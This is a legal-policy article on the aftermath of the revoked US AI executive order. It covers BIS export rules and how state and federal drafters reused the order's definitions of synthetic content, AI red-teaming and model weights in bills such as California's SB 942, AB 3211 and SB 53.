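President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded many of Biden's other orders. Three days later, he issued Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy.

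Revocation ended the order's instructions at once, including the reporting duty in section 4.2. It did not repeal regulations that agencies had already issued under authority Congress gave them. An agency normally has to issue another rule to repeal those.

The September 2024 proposal was never binding, and BIS appears not to have finalized it, so the quarterly reports never began. Revoking the order ended the instruction to survey AI developers, but BIS kept its power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act.

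The cloud-customer proposal also seems never to have been finalized. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) traces it mainly to two orders, Biden's and Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Revoking Biden's order weakened the legal basis for the reports on AI training but left in place the basis for checking foreign customers' identities.

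The Diffusion rule, including its definition of parameters, survived the revocation because BIS had issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It remained in the regulations for 22 months. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the agency told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

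The announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found in May 2026 that Commerce had only begun to rescind it and that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the instruction. In February 2026, BIS had sent the White House a final rule for review, apparently to rescind parts of the Diffusion rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

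The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This too is an interim final rule, in force since publication, with comments open until January 2027. The rule removed entry 4E091 but kept a few of the Diffusion rule's provisions on chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new restrictions concern advanced chips and remote access to them. BIS also now writes "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", following another Trump order.

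## What state and federal drafters took from the definitions

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS removed its own definition of model weights from the export rules in November 2026. Some of the order's wording is still in force in state law, mainly in California. State legislators and members of Congress also used the wording in bills that never became law, one of which repeats the order's main sentence on red-teaming almost exactly.

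### How to recognize a borrowing

Texts on the same subject often share words by coincidence, so a shared topic isn't enough to link a text to the order. A citation is the clearest evidence, and a statement by the drafters can also help if it identifies the order. Without either, the shared wording has to be so unusual that two drafters would be unlikely to choose it independently. "Red-teaming" alone isn't unusual enough, because security professionals used the word long before 2023. Neither is a definition of AI as a machine-based system with "human-defined objectives", since the order copied that from the U.S. Code and a state drafter could have done the same.

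California's SB 896 shows why a law's wording can be better evidence of its sources than what politicians say about it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, which concerns the state government's own use of generative AI, in September 2024. The press release printed in Carmichael Times' *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Generative AI Accountability Act* (2024) described it as building on "recent directives from President Joe Biden", which sounds like a reference to the order. Industry Insider's *Dodd's GenAI Accountability Act Bill Clears Hurdle* instead names the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is a set of principles, not an order.

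The bill's text is much stronger evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 July 2024, reprints the bill with the committee's proposed changes. The committee wanted to replace the bill's definition of generative AI, which covers the class of models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate "derived synthetic content". This definition copies section 3(p) of the order almost word for word, including the closing list of images, videos, audio, text and "other digital content". The drafters may have taken it from another document that quoted the order, but they are very unlikely to have written it independently.

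### "Derived synthetic content" in California law

The committee's replacement kept the odd phrase "derived synthetic content" and rearranged the rest. It defined generative AI as AI that can generate such content, which "emulates the structure and characteristics" of the AI's training data. Two weeks earlier, the committee had proposed nearly the same definition for another bill, SB 942, in its *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). Until then, SB 942 had described generative AI as "deep learning models" that produce content based on their training data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024).

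The committee amendment that added an adaptation of one of the order's definitions to SB 942 also deleted the bill's definition of "model," which matched the order's definition of an AI model almost exactly. The bill's drafters had therefore probably already borrowed from the order.

AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, gained the phrase later. In June 2024 the bill still covered AI in general, and the definitions listed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) did not include generative AI. An industry coalition including the trade group TechNet objected that the bill might cover regression models and "the most rudimentary prediction models". The enacted text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, defines generative AI in the committee's words. The objection may or may not have prompted the change,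 but the adapted definition now determines who has to publish. A lender with a three-number scoring formula might have had to describe its data under the June draft, but the law does not require it to, because the formula only produces scores.

Newsom signed all three bills in September 2024. AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. The duties in SB 942 began on 2 August 2026. The law requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' output, and to put a hidden disclosure of origin in the images, video and audio that those systems create.

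California's laws cleared up an ambiguity in the order by replacing "input data" with "training data." "Input data" could also mean whatever a user feeds into a trained model, such as a photograph to imitate. The laws also describe the content, rather than the model, as resembling the data, which is closer to how people normally talk about a picture generator.

None of the three laws, however, defines "synthetic content", a term that under the order arguably covered a bank statement compiled by computer. The omission matters little in California, because the reference to training data already excludes software that has no training data. The duties in SB 942 also depend on whether a provider's system created or altered an image, not on whether the image is "synthetic". California also left out the order's term "watermarking". The committee noted that the bill "very carefully avoids the term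 'watermark'", so that providers could choose other ways of marking content.

The order's other difficulty, how much editing counts as significant, came up again in 2026. SB 1000, a bill to amend SB 942, would have the detection tool ignore any "minor modification". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) lists such modifications, including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes in brightness. Sharpening a photo of a street would therefore be a minor modification even if it made a license plate legible. NIST, by contrast, had suggested considering how an edit affects people's interpretation of the content.

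A list is easier for software to apply than a test of meaning. It may also let through more than the drafters intended, because some AI "sharpening" tools add detail the camera never recorded. The Senate passed SB 1000 by 33 votes to 1, and the bill was before the Assembly committee in June 2026. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reported that legislators were still considering changes after the duties in SB 942 had begun.

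### A California bill that used both definitions

AB 3211, a 2024 bill on watermarks, contained the closest adaptation of the order. Its version of 10 June, published as the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), defines AI red-teaming and synthetic content. Legislators moved the bill to the inactive file on 31 August 2024, and it never became law.

The bill defines synthetic content as information that "a generative AI system" has produced or significantly modified. It drops the order's phrase "algorithms, including by AI", so a bank statement generated by a non-AI algorithm would no longer count. Human-made content remains "nonsynthetic" after minor changes that do not significantly alter its "perceived contents or meaning", such as adjusting the contrast of a photograph or correcting the spelling in a letter. Under this test, using AI to make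 a license plate legible could be a significant change, but using it to sharpen the edges of buildings would not be.

But the drafters also made the definition circular. The bill defines a generative AI system as one that generates "derived synthetic content", and synthetic content as what a generative AI system produces or significantly modifies. To decide whether a photo editor is a generative AI system, a reader must ask whether its output is synthetic, which depends on whether the editor is a generative AI system. The order avoided this by defining synthetic content in terms of algorithms, and SB 942 avoids it by referring to training data.

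In Congress, the COPIED Act would split the order's definition in two. Senators introduced this bill on labeling content in July 2024 and again in April 2025, and it appears not to have become law. It uses "synthetic content" for information wholly generated by algorithms and "synthetically-modified content" for information significantly modified by them. A label could then distinguish an invented photograph from a retouched one. But the bill, like the order, refers to algorithms in general, so the bank statement would probably still count as synthetic.

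AB 3211's definition of AI red-teaming is even closer to the order's. It repeats "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and the order's list of flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The June amendments narrowed "AI system" to "generative AI system". The drafters left out the order's references to controlled environments, dedicated teams and adversarial methods, all of which the order made optional.

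The duties in AB 3211 filled most of the gaps that critics had found in the order's definition:

- Providers had to test whether people could easily remove watermarks from synthetic content, or add false ones to genuine content.
- If users could download and modify a system, the provider also had to test whether they could disable its watermarking.
- Outside experts had to take part.
- The tests had to take place before each new system's release and every year afterwards.
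- Providers had to publish summaries and send full reports to the state's Department of Technology within six months.

This is probably the best use any legislator made of the definition. A company couldn't have met the duty by having five employees spend an afternoon trying to get phishing emails out of a chatbot, because that would have tested for the wrong thing and involved no outsiders. But the bill gave no measure of success, so if an expert needed two days to remove a watermark, the company and the state might have disagreed about whether that was "easily" done.

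The order's wording may also have reached New Mexico. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Synthetic Content Accountability Act*, a 2025 bill, defines AI red-teaming as "structured testing of a generative artificial intelligence system". It also uses California's definition of AI, so its drafters probably took the order's wording from California's AB 3211 rather than from the order itself.

### Red-teaming as a legal defense

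The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), often called the Colorado AI Act, defined red teaming by cross-reference. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, for example about loans, jobs or housing. A company could defend itself against the state's attorney general by showing that it had found and cured a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming", as the National Institute of Standards and Technology "defined or used" those terms. The company also had to comply with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, and it had the burden of proof.

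The act does not mention the order but is indirectly linked to it through NIST documents that restated or adapted the order's definition. This had one advantage, because those documents remained in place after Trump revoked the order.

The difficulty was that NIST has no single definition of red teaming. Suppose a lender tests its scoring system with 500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then finds and corrects discrimination. NIST's cybersecurity glossary defines a red team as a group that imitates an attack on an organization's security, so this test would not count as red teaming. It would count under NIST's drafts on the misuse of large models, which restate the order's definition and so cover discriminatory outputs. But those drafts never became final, and they leave discrimination to other guidance. NIST's Generative AI Profile describes red teaming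 of generative models, and the lender's scoring system is not a generative model.

The words "or used" widened the range further, since they arguably included any sense in which NIST had used the term. The legislators also did not specify whether NIST's meaning was fixed in May 2024, when the governor signed the act, or could change with later publications, though they did specify "the latest version" of the risk framework.

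The lender could probably have qualified for the same defense in another way, because it also covered violations that a company found through "an internal review process" or through feedback it had encouraged from users. The meaning of red teaming would have mattered mainly when outside testers found the problem, since their work might not count as internal. The attorney general could also have clarified the defense by issuing rules.

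Nobody ever relied on the red-teaming defense, because Colorado replaced the whole act before its duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026, the date given by Morrison Foerster (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It contains neither the defense nor any reference to NIST. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the company gets notice and 60 days to do so, unless it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

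The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains a similar defense. A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The law does not define these terms or tie them to NIST. It cites NIST's Generative AI Profile only in a separate clause, which protects companies that find violations through internal review and substantially comply with the profile or a similar framework.

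Nothing in this wording shows that the Texas drafters used the order's definition. The list of feedback, testing and internal review is much closer to Colorado's. The lack of a definition hardly matters, because the clause covers "testing" of any kind. A Texas lender would only have to show that it had run a test, while the Colorado lender would have had to argue about what NIST meant.

The Texas defense is odd for a different reason. Most of the law's prohibitions on private companies require intent, such as an intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. Testing can show what a system does but not what its developer intended, and a company that deliberately built a discriminatory system would already know it had. The defense might help a company whose managers learn from a test what one of their departments has done.

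Congress came closest to the order's definition in the Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill. The bill described AI red-teaming as structured adversarial testing to identify an AI system's risks, flaws and vulnerabilities. The order's definition was mostly similar but made adversarial methods optional. Under the bill, the lender's 500 pairs of applications might not have counted as red-teaming, since nobody was trying to attack or trick the system. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

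### Model weights and the training condition

Drafters of laws on the largest AI models adapted the definition of a model weight with one addition. The adapted definition appears in California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and in SB 53, which he signed a year later and which took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature also used it in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

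All three texts follow the order in referring to a "numerical parameter" that "helps determine" how a model turns inputs into outputs. That combination is distinctive enough to make borrowing likely, though none of them credits the order. They add that the parameter must be "adjusted through training".

The state texts count a number as a model weight only if training has adjusted it. The order's definition has no such condition, so it also covers numbers that people set by hand and the random numbers with which a neural network usually starts. The random numbers count because they already help determine the network's output, even though that output is gibberish. BIS reached a similar result to the state texts in January 2025, when it controlled values "learned during training", but SB 1047 had the condition first.

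The condition suits laws that aim to prevent theft, as it suited BIS's export controls. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The condition makes little practical difference in SB 53, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and training sets nearly all the numbers in such a model. It would matter more in a law on credit scoring or hiring.

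Colorado's new law mentions "model weights" without defining them. When a lender's automated system contributes to a loan refusal, the applicant can ask for a human review. The reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind the result, but the lender doesn't have to disclose "proprietary source code, model weights, or other trade secrets". Suppose the lender's formula deducts 40 points for each missed payment. The reviewer has to know that missed payments were a principal factor, but whether the lender may withhold the number 40 could depend on how "model weights" is defined. If the formula counts as AI, 40 is a model weight under the order wherever it came from, but under California's wording only if a computer learned it from past loans. Such a dispute may seldom arise, because "other trade secrets" would probably protect any number the lender had kept secret.
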